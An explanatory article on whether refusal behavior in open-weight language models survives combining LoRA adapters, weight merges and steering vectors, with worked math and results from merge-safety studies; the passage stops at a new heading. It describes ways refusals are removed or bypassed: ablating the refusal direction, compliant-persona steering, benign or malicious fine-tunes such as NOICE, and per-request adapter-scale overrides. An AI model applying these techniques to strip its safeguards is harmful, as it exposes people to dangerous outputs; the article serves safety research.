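# Does safety behavior survive when adapters, merged models and steering vectors are combined?

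## Adapters, merging, steering and safety training

An open-weight language model is one whose weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can download and change. Retraining all the weights is expensive, so developers who want a model for legal drafting or for Danish often choose a cheaper method. Some train a small add-on, called an adapter, and attach it to the model. Others merge several existing models by averaging their weights. Steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing the weights. A component is one adapter, one model used in a merge, or one steering vector. A combination is the exact set of components, with their strengths and order, that runs together on one base model.

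The base model has usually had safety training, in which its developer taught it to refuse requests such as help with poisoning someone. Each component changes the model after that training. The maker of a component may check that the model still refuses with that component attached. But users get whatever combination the deployer has put together, and the effect of several changes at once may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

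### Refusal training and its scores

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and a model with no other training will continue a request for a poison much as it continues a request for a soup. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, describe refusal training as the main remedy. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects harmful requests $x$, writes refusals $y$ as the answers, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

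$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$. A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses two answers to the same request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Developers mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model that sees only refusals learns to refuse everything. Safety behavior therefore has several parts: the model has to recognise harm, refuse it, and still answer the rest.

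Li and colleagues caution, drawing on earlier work, that refusal training suppresses a model's unsafe capabilities without erasing them. The knowledge stays in the weights, so a later change only has to disrupt the refusal to make it accessible again.

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{Judge}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)) = \text{unsafe}\right].$$

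Here $H$ is the set of harmful test requests, and the judge is normally a second language model that reads each answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a study of why refusals are fragile, uses this form. A lower ASR is safer, and a well-trained model starts close to zero. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. It has to accompany the ASR because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless.

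A low ASR can also come from a broken model. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to classify answers as safe, jailbroken or non-comprehensible, and non-comprehensible answers do not count as successful attacks. This matters for combinations because they can damage a model's fluency as well as its refusals. Some papers instead report a refusal rate, where higher is safer. ASR and refusal rate do not always add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing harmful.

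Researchers draw the requests from shared benchmarks. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful instructions, so one changed answer moves the ASR by one percentage point. It also has harmless requests for measuring false refusals. HarmBench, from 2024, is a larger collection of harmful behaviors with its own trained classifier as judge. HEx-PHI is another set of harmful requests, common in work on fine-tuning. Scores from different benchmarks or judges are not interchangeable, so comparing a component with a combination is not very informative unless both were tested with the same benchmark and judge.

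### Three kinds of component

A layer of a language model multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Ordinary fine-tuning would learn a change to $W$ as large as $W$ itself. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes $W$ and learns two thin matrices whose product is the change. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, write the result as

$$h = xW + xAB,$$

so the layer behaves as though its weights were $W + AB$. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, $A$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $B$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. With $d = 4096$ and $r = 32$, the two matrices hold one sixty-fourth as many numbers as $W$. Training normally starts with $B$ at zero, so that a new adapter changes nothing until it has learned something. PEFT, the adapter library of the company Hugging Face, also multiplies the product by a fixed scale, by default a setting called `lora_alpha`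 divided by $r$, according to the library's documentation page, Hugging Face's *LoRA*. An adapter therefore has a strength as well as a content, and doubling the scale doubles the change to the weights.

Training very few parameters can be enough to produce refusals. Zhang and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-3-8B on general instructions plus 2,000 safety instructions. A standard LoRA adapter, with trainable parameters equal to about 1% of the model's weights, reached a refusal rate of 91.6% on HEx-PHI. A sparse version with 0.05% reached 93.8%. These results make it less surprising that a small change can also remove refusals.

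Merging works on whole models. Call the base weights $\theta_0$ and the weights after fine-tuning on task $t$ $\theta_t$. The task vector is the difference, $\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$, and a weighted merge is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_t \lambda_t \tau_t.$$

When the weights $\lambda_t$ sum to one, this is a weighted average of the fine-tuned models, but they don't have to sum to one. A negative $\lambda_t$ subtracts what a fine-tune added. For merging adapters, Hugging Face's *Model merging* guide recommends starting with every weight at 1.0 and reports that larger values typically give better results. At such settings, the merged model can be further from the base than any of the fine-tuned models it combines. A LoRA adapter is a special case, since its product $AB$ is the task vector for the matrix it changes.

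Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks produces rubbish. The hidden units of each network have settled into an arbitrary order, so the average mixes units that have nothing to do with each other. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey, call a shared starting point the most important condition for success. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint keep their units aligned and stay close together, and the survey gives a bound for the midpoint of two such models:

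$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\right) \le \tfrac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1 - \theta_2\rVert^2.$$

The constant $L$ measures how sharply the loss $\mathcal{L}$ can curve. The bound is reassuring only about the data the loss covers. If that data contains no harmful requests, the bound doesn't apply to refusals.

Several refinements are meant to reduce conflicts between task vectors. TIES ("trim, elect, merge") deletes redundant entries, chooses a positive or negative sign for each remaining parameter's combined change, and averages only the values with that sign. DARE ("drop and rescale") deletes entries at random and scales up the rest to compensate, often as preparation for another method such as TIES. SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line, which avoids the loss of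 length that comes from averaging two diverging vectors. These methods combine parameters according to sign, size, angle or chance, and none of them identifies the parameters that refusals depend on.

Steering happens while the model runs. At each layer a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, holds a vector of activations for every token of text. A steering vector $v$ is a fixed direction that the developer adds to it:

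$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v.$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. Li and colleagues audit contrastive activation addition, which uses multiple-choice questions where one option shows a trait and the other its opposite. A researcher runs each question with each answer, records the activations at the answer letter, subtracts one from the other and averages the differences. The resulting vector can make the model more or less sycophantic, for instance, without training. It may also shift the ASR, depending on how much it overlaps with the model's refusal direction.

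### The refusal direction

Researchers find that direction with almost the same arithmetic. They run a model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, record the activation at the last token of each, and subtract the means:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x).$$

Computing a refusal vector does not take much data. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) used 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, and rescaled the difference in activations between the two sets to length one. Each layer gives a different vector, so Li and colleagues tested the candidates on a validation set and kept the one that controlled refusals best. They treat it as a workable proxy for something that may be more complicated.

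The method comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They first removed the vector $r$ from the activations at every layer and token position, replacing each activation $h$ with $h - \hat r(\hat r \cdot h)$, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. Chat models that had refused nearly all of the JailbreakBench instructions then produced unsafe answers. Next they added $r$ while the models read harmless instructions, and the models refused those. They therefore call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

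Later work finds more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of perpendicular directions where any mixture with non-negative weights also controls refusal. They call such a set a cone, and they found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) describes the search as optimising for three effects. Removing the directions must make the model answer harmful requests, adding them must make it refuse harmless ones, and removing them must leave its answers to harmless requests unchanged.

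*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague, and found a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the rest. Steering along any of the directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, but removing directions showed that other refusal components remained. The paper attributes these results to a shared core with category-specific features around it. This may also reconcile them with the 2024 result, if the difference in means captures most of the core. A component that overlaps little with one refusal direction could still act on another, so screening it against a single direction is not enough to clear it.

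### One harmless fine-tune can weaken refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its refusals even when nobody intends it. Such fine-tuning uses the same objective that teaches refusals, but the data contains no refusals and nothing in the objective preserves the earlier behavior.

Research since then has mostly studied which harmless data causes the damage and what it damages. He et al. (2024) showed that training on harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, either in the model's internal representations or in the gradients they produce, degrades safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) constructs harmless inputs that the model wrongly refuses, pairs them with harmless answers, and studies when training on these pairs also makes the model comply with harmful requests. A developer could cause this unintentionally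 by fine-tuning an over-cautious model to be more helpful.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that take speech and other sound as input, using four harmless datasets and two safety benchmarks. After fine-tuning, the jailbreak success rate, in effect an ASR, rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That maximum comes from data filtered by proximity to harmful material, so it shows how bad a harmless fine-tune can be, not what a typical one does. The models still detected harm internally after they had stopped refusing it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* offers a compatible explanation for text models, arguing that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a routing mechanism on the output side of the network that turns recognition into refusal. It argues that this also explains why refusals are recoverable.

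All of these results concern a single fine-tune, so they describe a component before it is combined with others. An adapter for medical notes or SQL queries may have already lowered the model's refusals before anyone adds a second component, and its training data can look harmless. The adapter may also come from someone who meant harm. *Safety Offset Learning* lists attacks that encode harmful examples so that each one looks innocuous, and another attack, NOICE, that trains on harmless requests with answers that first refuse and then comply. Reading the training data would not reliably catch either kind.

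### Which tools combine components

Whether users ever encounter a combination of adapters depends on the serving software. Many serving engines advertise support for multiple LoRA adapters, but this often means switching between adapters rather than combining them. SGLang can process requests for up to eight adapters in one batch by default, but in the examples in its *LoRA Serving* guide, each input gets one adapter or none. The widely used engine vLLM also selects the adapter separately for each request. Its *LoRA Adapters* documentation states that "we only allow one LoRA per prompt" in a passage on adapters that switch on automatically for audio or images. If a prompt contains both kinds of input and each has its own registered adapter, vLLM applies neither, so someone who had tested each adapter alone would be serving a model without either.

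Other tools do run several components on one request. The server in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, accepts a list of LoRA adapters and a list of steering vectors (called control vectors). Debian's *llama-server* manual page lists options for setting a separate scale for each item and a layer range for the vectors, so one command can start a model with both adapters and steering. A change to the code, *server : allow using LoRA adapters per-request*, lets a field in each request override the server-wide adapter scales. Unless the deployer blocks that field, the sender of a request can choose a combination that nobody has tested.

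Hugging Face's libraries can run one adapter at a time or several together. In Transformers, `set_adapter` activates one adapter and disables the others, while `enable_adapters` turns on every adapter attached to the model, according to the *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide. PEFT can also activate a list of adapters of different types, and its *Mixed adapter types* page warns that their order can affect the output. For every token, PEFT's Arrow router compares the model's activations with a signature of each adapter, picks the closest few (three by default) and blends their outputs. The combination therefore changes from token to token, so a deployer has no single mixture to test.

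The remaining route is to combine first and serve afterwards. The toolkit mergekit builds a new model from several parents. PEFT's `merge_and_unload` folds an adapter into the base weights, and its `add_weighted_adapter` turns several adapters into one, with a choice of methods that includes TIES and DARE. The choice affects more than speed. For two adapters with weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, joining the thin matrices end to end gives the exact weighted sum $\alpha_1 A_1B_1 + \alpha_2 A_2B_2$. Linear merging, in the form that Zhang and colleagues give, adds the $A$ matrices together and the $B$ matrices together before multiplying, and the result is

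$$\alpha_1^2 A_1B_1 + \alpha_2^2 A_2B_2 + \alpha_1\alpha_2\,(A_1B_2 + A_2B_1).$$

Each term in the bracket combines half of one adapter with half of the other. Nobody trained these changes, and testing either adapter alone would not cover them. PEFT's default method, `svd`, instead compresses the combined change to a set rank, by default the highest among the input adapters, and discards whatever that rank cannot represent.

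A merged adapter combines several adapters in one file, which vLLM and SGLang load like any other adapter. Users can therefore still encounter combinations even though each request is limited to one adapter.

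## How combined changes add up and interfere

Two components that each pass a safety test can still fail when combined. Their effects may add up until the model stops refusing, or one component may change what the other does. Both can happen with adapters, merged models and steering vectors.

### Safety margins

In an invented example, a model scores every request along its refusal direction and refuses when the score is above 6. One harmful request scores 10, so the model refuses it with a margin of 4. One component lowers the score by 2.5 and a second lowers it by 2.0.

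| What runs | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | refuses |
| First component | 7.5 | refuses |
| Second component | 8.0 | refuses |
| Both, added at full strength | 5.5 | answers |
| Both, averaged at half strength | 7.75 | refuses |

Each component would have an ASR of zero if tested separately. ASR only measures which side of the threshold a request falls on, so the first component's score does not show that it has used up more than half of the margin.

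Averaging components is safer than adding them at full strength. If effects add and the weights sum to one, the combined shift is a weighted mean of the separate shifts, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Adding at full strength has no such limit. Testing every pair of components can still miss a failure in the full set. If three components each lower a score of 10 by 1.8, any two leave it at 6.4 and the model refuses, but all three leave it at 4.6 and the model no longer refuses. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, make the general point that compatible pairs do not guarantee a compatible larger set.

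A benchmark contains many requests, each with its own margin. In the example, the first component alone would flip requests with margins up to 2.5, and both together would flip those with margins up to 4.5. How much the ASR rises depends on how many requests have margins between those two values, which will differ between models and benchmarks.

Real models partly fit this picture. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) describes the projection onto the refusal direction as strongly controlling whether a model refuses. An adapter can also act much like a shift along one direction. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recorded what a LoRA layer added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. In nearly all cases the added vectors lay along a single line, although their size and sign could depend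 on the text. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added refusal directions to several models, which generally increased refusals, but the size of the increase varied substantially between model families. Refusal also involves more than one direction, so a single score with a sharp threshold is a simplification.

### Cross terms in LoRA merging

Unlike concatenation, linear merging adds the cross terms $A_1B_2$ and $A_2B_1$ to the two trained changes.

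In a LoRA layer, $A$ reads the input and $B$ writes to the output. Suppose the first input coordinate is active for medical questions and the second for role-play, and the second output coordinate feeds the refusal score. The first adapter responds to medical questions by changing the style of the answer, which is the first output coordinate. The second responds to role-play by lowering the refusal score by 2:

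$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad B_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad B_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two ways of merging give different 2-by-2 matrices:

$$A_1B_1 + A_2B_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & -2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (A_1+A_2)(B_1+B_2) = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -2\\1 & -2\end{pmatrix}.$$

A medical question is the input $(1, 0)$, which picks out the top row. The concatenated adapter adds $(1, 0)$, which leaves the refusal score unchanged, while the linear merge adds $(1, -2)$, which lowers it by 2. The drop comes from the product $A_1B_2$, since neither adapter alone lowers refusals on medical questions.

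The two trained changes in this example are orthogonal, since no entry is non-zero in both, but this does not protect against interference. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, point out that orthogonality concerns the products $A_1B_1$ and $A_2B_2$ and does not constrain the mixed products. Merging $N$ adapters creates $N(N-1)$ mixed products, so four adapters create 12 and eight create 56. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) gives a reason to expect trouble: nothing guarantees that one adapter's $B$ can use the representation that another adapter's $A$ produces.

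Studies disagree about how much merging the matrices separately harms performance. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) found that it typically lowered average performance by more than 10% compared with merging the products. Pulici and colleagues trained one adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles and merged up to 32 of them. They tested each merge on questions about an article included in the prompt, then divided its score by that of the article's own adapter. Scores with and without cross terms differed by at most 0.035, and where the difference was clear it favoured the merge with cross terms, though the other merge had also lost some detail when they compressed it to the original rank. They suggest, but did not test, that cross terms do little harm when adapters have learned to respond to similar input directions, as theirs had. If so, cross terms would do more harm in merging a safety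 adapter with a coding adapter than in merging two encyclopedia adapters. Neither study measured refusals, but Zhang and colleagues did, and with their standard LoRA adapters linear merging preserved fewer refusals than concatenation.

Part of the confusion comes from scale, because weighting both of an adapter's matrices squares the weight on their product, as *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) also notes. Pulici and colleagues overlooked this in their first merges. They multiplied both matrices by $1/N$, so with eight adapters each trained change was added at one sixty-fourth of its strength instead of one eighth. The merged score fell smoothly from 0.82 with four articles to 0.62 with 32, and they attributed the decline to merging the matrices separately. When they multiplied each matrix by $1/\sqrt{N}$ instead, the decline disappeared.

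Libraries apply merging weights differently. Version 0.18.1 of PEFT uses square-root weights, according to Pulici and colleagues, so two adapters merged at 0.5 each keep half of their trained changes, and the cross terms are also halved. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the documentation of another adapter library, gives a formula for the default "linear" strategy that multiplies both matrices by the full weight, so a setting of 0.5 leaves a quarter of each trained change. Negative weights are more dangerous, because a weight of −1 on both matrices flips both signs and leaves their product unchanged. A developer who tried to subtract a harmful adapter this way would add it instead. AdapterHub offers a separate strategy that negates only $B$.

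The pruning methods differ in the same way. In PEFT, the variants with "svd" in their names work on the product of the two matrices, while the others work on the stored matrices. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* explains this for magnitude pruning. The choice changes the result for TIES, because choosing signs for the entries of $A$ and $B$ is not the same as choosing signs for the entries of $AB$. Two developers can therefore report a TIES merge of the same adapters at the same weights and have different models.

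### Interaction

Cross terms are an accident of one way of merging. Components can also affect each other when the deployer adds the trained changes exactly. To measure this, let $S$ be a safety score where higher is safer, such as the refusal score above, and test all four cases:

$$I = S(\text{both}) - S(\text{first}) - S(\text{second}) + S(\text{neither}).$$

The quantity $I$ is the interaction. The change in $S$ from adding both components equals the sum of the changes from adding each alone, plus $I$. Ji and colleagues use the same identity for a loss, and it holds exactly for any score. In the margin example, $I = 5.5 - 7.5 - 8.0 + 10 = 0$, so the combination is unsafe even though the components do not interact.

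For small changes to the weights, calculus shows where interaction comes from. Call the changes $a$ and $b$, with their strengths already included, and let $g$ be the vector of first derivatives of $S$ at the base weights $\theta_0$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Then

$$S(\theta_0 + a) \approx S(\theta_0) + g^\top a + \tfrac{1}{2}a^\top H a.$$

The same formula holds for $b$ and for $a + b$. Substituting all three into the definition cancels the constants, the first-derivative terms, and the terms that involve only $a$ or only $b$. What remains is

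$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a^\top H b + b^\top H a\right) = a^\top H b,$$

where the last step uses the symmetry of $H$. Each entry of $H$ measures how far the effect of moving one weight depends on the value of another weight. The expression $a^\top H b$ adds this up over every pairing of a weight that the first component moves with a weight that the second moves. In words, it is the amount by which one component alters the effect of the other.

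A model with only two weights illustrates this. Suppose the score is their product, $S = w_1w_2$, as when one layer feeds into the next, with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 5$. The first component lowers $w_1$ by 0.5, which gives 7.5. The second lowers $w_2$ by 1, which gives 8. These are the single-component scores from the margin example, but together the components give $1.5 \times 4 = 6$ instead of 5.5. The interaction is $(-0.5)\times(-1) = +0.5$, so the score falls slightly less than the sum of the separate effects. Now suppose the first component is a safety adapter that raises $w_1$ by 0.5. Alone, it raises the score to 12.5. With the second component present, the score is $2.5 \times 4 = 10$, half a point below what adding the separate effects would give, because the adapter's benefit depends on $w_2$, which the second component lowered. *DisTaC* (2025), which proposes a way to prepare task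 vectors for merging, also concludes that the cross term can have either sign for losses in general.

The components in this example change different weights, so their updates are orthogonal, but they still interact because $a^\top H b$ can be nonzero even when $a^\top b = 0$. Similarly, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found directions orthogonal to the usual refusal direction that still influenced it when removed. Components can also do damage without interacting. Ji and colleagues construct two scores, $x - 2y$ for one task and $y - 2x$ for another, and two specialists. One raises $x$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and the other raises $y$ by $\varepsilon$. Each improves its own task by $\varepsilon$, but adding them leaves both tasks $\varepsilon$ below the base, and averaging them leaves both $\varepsilon/2$ below. The scores are linear, so $H$ is zero. All of the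 loss comes from the harm each specialist does to the other's task, which testing each specialist on both tasks would have revealed.

Their experiments show how often this happens, although with ordinary tasks instead of safety. They perturbed models at random and kept the perturbations that improved a task such as school mathematics or programming. Averaging the best perturbation for each of two tasks improved both tasks in 26.9% of 525 trials, on five models with at least 1.5 billion parameters. In 57.9% of trials, the merged model did worse than the base model on at least one task, even though the average gain over the two tasks was positive. In a procedure that also tested candidate merges before accepting one, preferring pairs whose updates overlapped less raised joint success slightly, from 49.1% to 53.1%. Accepted merges still left a task worse off in 17.1% of all trials.

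The formula requires a smooth score, but published safety results are mostly counts of refusals, which can give a different result. In the margin example, scoring each refusal as 1 and each answer as 0 gives $I = 0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$, the most negative value possible when the model refuses in the other three cases, even though the underlying effects simply add. So a negative interaction in refusal rates can mean that one component altered the other, or only that two ordinary shifts together crossed a threshold. Measuring activations along the refusal direction as well as counting refusals would help distinguish these two explanations.

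### Strength and order

Changing the components' strengths affects their interaction more than their separate contributions. If a deployer halves both $a$ and $b$, the first-derivative effects halve, but the interaction $a^\top H b$ falls to a quarter. For small changes, the combined effect is approximately quadratic in the strengths. *MAP* (2024), a method for choosing merge weights, tests about 20 pairs of strengths for two task vectors, fits a quadratic to each task's metric, and uses the fit to predict untested settings. A quadratic in two strengths has six coefficients and one in eight strengths has 45, so the number of tests needed grows much more slowly than the number of possible settings. The approximation is least reliable near a sharp threshold, which is where refusals change.

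Ji and colleagues also give a bound for larger changes. If $H$ never stretches a vector by more than a factor $K$ anywhere between the four models, the interaction is at most $K\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert$ in size. They did not establish $K$ for any language model, so the bound shows how interaction scales but does not give a safe limit. Summing two updates moves the model in the same direction as averaging them with equal weights, but farther. They calculate that two orthogonal updates of length $r$ have a sum of length $\sqrt{2}\,r$ and an average of length $r/\sqrt{2}$, so a comparison of the two merges also compares models at different distances from the base. *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference* (Su, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes updates that point in opposing directions as a source of interference. Such updates partly cancel, which makes their sum shorter.

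Averaging also dilutes useful components. In an average of $N$ adapters, each keeps $1/N$ of its strength. Pulici and colleagues calculate that if the updates are nearly orthogonal and similar in size, the ratio of one adapter's contribution to the combined contribution of the rest is $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, which is 1 for two adapters and about 0.2 for 25. In their experiments with 16 or more articles, merges kept 87% to 89% of the specialists' advantage when the article was in the prompt, which mostly measured a reading skill that all the adapters shared. Without the article, the test depended on what only one adapter had learned, and merges kept just 12% to 16% of the advantage, which was not clearly above zero. A safety adapter averaged with many task adapters may similarly lose most of its effect, unless the others also preserve refusals.

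An adapter's strength depends on its own scale as well as its merge weight. Hugging Face documents an option called rank-stabilized LoRA that divides `lora_alpha` by $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$. At rank 64, this makes the scale eight times larger for the same `lora_alpha`.

Order makes no difference when a deployer adds weight changes to one base, because $\theta_0 + a + b$ and $\theta_0 + b + a$ are the same model. It starts to matter when each step works on the result of the step before. Averaging models $M_1$ and $M_2$ and then averaging the result with $M_3$ gives

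$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}M_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}M_2\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}M_3 = \tfrac{1}{4}M_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}M_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}M_3.$$

Suppose one of the three models is harmful and lowers the refusal score from 10 to 1, while the other two leave it at 10. If the harmful model is merged last, the merged model scores 5.5 and answers the request. If it is merged first or second, the merged model scores 7.75 and refuses.

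In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) built merges this way, adding one model at a time at a weight of 0.5, using linear averaging, SLERP and TIES. They trained a selector to choose the order for a target task and compared its choices with random orders, keeping the sequence of methods the same. They measured what share of the gap between the other models and the task's expert each merge closed. In three-way merges of 7-billion-parameter models, the chosen order closed 47 percentage points more of that gap than random orders for code, 21 for tasks that use retrieved documents, 16 for mathematics and 11 for multilingual tasks. Some of this effect may just reflect which model received half of the weight, although SLERP and TIES also depend on grouping for other reasons.

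Order can matter less when many models are merged. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) permuted the order of models merged with DARE and found that, for a 32-billion-parameter base, the spread in loss across orders fell from about 0.086 with one added model to 0.015 with eight. With six or more, choosing an order brought little benefit. But the loss is averaged over domains, so a change in one behavior, such as refusal, might not show up in it.

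The best place for a safety component in the merging order depends on the merging method. Repeated averaging favours the last model, and *Merging Models on the Fly Without Retraining* (2025) warns that information from earlier models gradually fades when models arrive one at a time. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) tested a method with the opposite bias. It removes from each new update whatever overlaps with the updates already merged, so later updates lose the most. On a set of image-classification tasks, early tasks kept nearly all their accuracy, with 99.59% on handwritten digits, while one of the later tasks fell to 36.14%. Average accuracy was 69.64%, compared with 88.03% when the method processed all the updates together, which also made the result independent of order.

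Training one adapter on top of another depends on order for a different reason. The second round starts from weights that already include the first change, and it can overwrite that change as well as add to it. Zhang and colleagues trained adapters on safety data and then continued training them on language understanding, mathematics or code. With standard LoRA, refusals declined severely, most of all after training on language understanding, which had about 170,000 examples. Restricting the second round to a sparse set of parameters preserved refusals best. Reversing the stages would put the safety data last, so a description such as "a safety adapter plus a task adapter" is incomplete unless it includes the training order or specifies that the adapters were trained separately.

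Steering vectors added at different layers act in the order of those layers. If an early vector $u$ is added to the activation $h$, and $F$ stands for the layers between it and a later vector $v$, the activation after both additions is $F(h + u) + v$. The later vector is unchanged, but it is added to an activation that the early one has altered. Weight changes in early layers can also alter the activations that later layers receive. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) therefore merges a network from front to back and fits each part to the activations it will receive from the parts already merged.

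*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* shows that the effect of a refusal vector can depend heavily on the layer where it is added. The paper steered two models towards a compliant persona at layer 20, then added a refusal vector at different layers. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.4% of harmful requests without steering and 1.6% with the persona vector alone. Adding the refusal vector at layer 14, before the persona vector, raised this only to 2.6%. Adding it at layer 22 raised it to 42.8%, and adding it at both 22 and 24 raised it to 65.5%. Qwen2.5-7B refused 69.0% without steering and 31.9% with the persona vector alone. Adding the refusal vector early lowered this to 23.0%, while adding it at layer 22 raised it to 69.6%. The paper cautions that early addition may cause a separate failure, so position relative to the persona vector may not explain the whole difference.

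## What merged models keep and lose

Some merged models refused harmful requests about as reliably as their parents did, while others were less safe than any parent. A merged model is a single set of weights, so researchers can score it with the same tests as its parents. Most of the experiments in this section score each parent alone as well as the combination.

### A chat model merged with a specialist

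In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to evaluate the safety of merged models. They merged chat models that had learned to refuse harmful requests with specialist models that often answered them. One pair was Mistral-7B-Instruct and MAmmoTH-2-7B, a science and mathematics model. The other was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model. Each model and each merge answered 1,733 unsafe prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers. The safety score is the percentage of answers judged safe, or 100% minus the ASR.

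They used the chat model as the base of each merge. The task vector is therefore the specialist's weights minus the chat model's, and it includes the specialist's weaker refusals as well as its domain skill. To set the merge weights, they tried a large grid of settings and reported the merge with the best domain accuracy. They also used EvoMM, an evolutionary search that builds a batch of merged models, scores them, and samples the next batch of weights near the best one. They ran this search once with only domain questions and once with harmful questions added, for which refusals counted as the correct answers. The table gives the results for TIES merging, in percent.

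| Model | Mistral pair: safety | Mistral pair: science accuracy | Llama pair: safety | Llama pair: biology accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist alone | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| Merge, grid search | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| Merge, search on domain questions | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Merge, search on domain and safety questions | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |

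When the search used only domain questions, the Mistral merge was less safe than both of its parents. The loss of safety did not come with a gain in skill, since the merge was also less accurate at science than the merges from the other two searches. Adding safety questions to the search raised its safety score by 16.5 points and its accuracy by 2.2 points.

The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", fits the Mistral pair better than the Llama pair. The parents' safety scores average about 78 for the Mistral pair and 73 for the Llama pair. No TIES merge of the Mistral pair beat its parents' average, but every TIES merge of the Llama pair did, even though that pair included OpenBioLLM, the least safe parent in the study. A deployer who used the parents' average to predict a merge's safety would have overestimated it for most of the Mistral merges and underestimated it for the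 Llama ones.

The source of the domain questions also mattered. In the main experiments, the parent models generated the questions and answers. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced these with 1,000 real benchmark questions, the domain-only search on the Llama pair produced a merge with a safety score of 89.7 instead of 79.8. This is close to the grid search result, even though the search still used no safety data. At least for this pair, much of the damage seems to have come from searching with poor questions and was not necessary for domain skill.

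Building the safety data took no human labelling. An uncensored model wrote harmful questions, the parents answered them, and Llama Guard 2 picked out the refusals. The search then minimised

$$L = L_{\text{safety}} + \alpha L_{\text{domain}},$$

with $\alpha = 0.3$. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 lowered the Llama merge's safety from 96.0 to 88.9 and left its accuracy almost unchanged. As few as 200 questions of each type were enough for a score of 95.6. Two features of the design may flatter these numbers. The same classifier selected the refusals for the search and graded the final answers, and the study did not measure false refusals, so a merge could have gained safety partly by refusing more of everything.

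The losses were larger with three parents. Mistral scored 91.6, the mathematics model WizardMath 80.0, and MAmmoTH 65.0. Searching on domain questions alone gave a TIES merge that scored 49.1, so it answered about half of the unsafe prompts unsafely. Adding the safety questions raised the TIES score to 76.6, and raised the score for DARE followed by TIES (DARE-TIES) from 48.3 to 81.1. The best of these merges still scored 10.5 points below Mistral. Hammoud and colleagues also caution that their method needs at least one safe parent, because the merged model gets its refusals from its parents.

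### Merges that kept refusing plain requests
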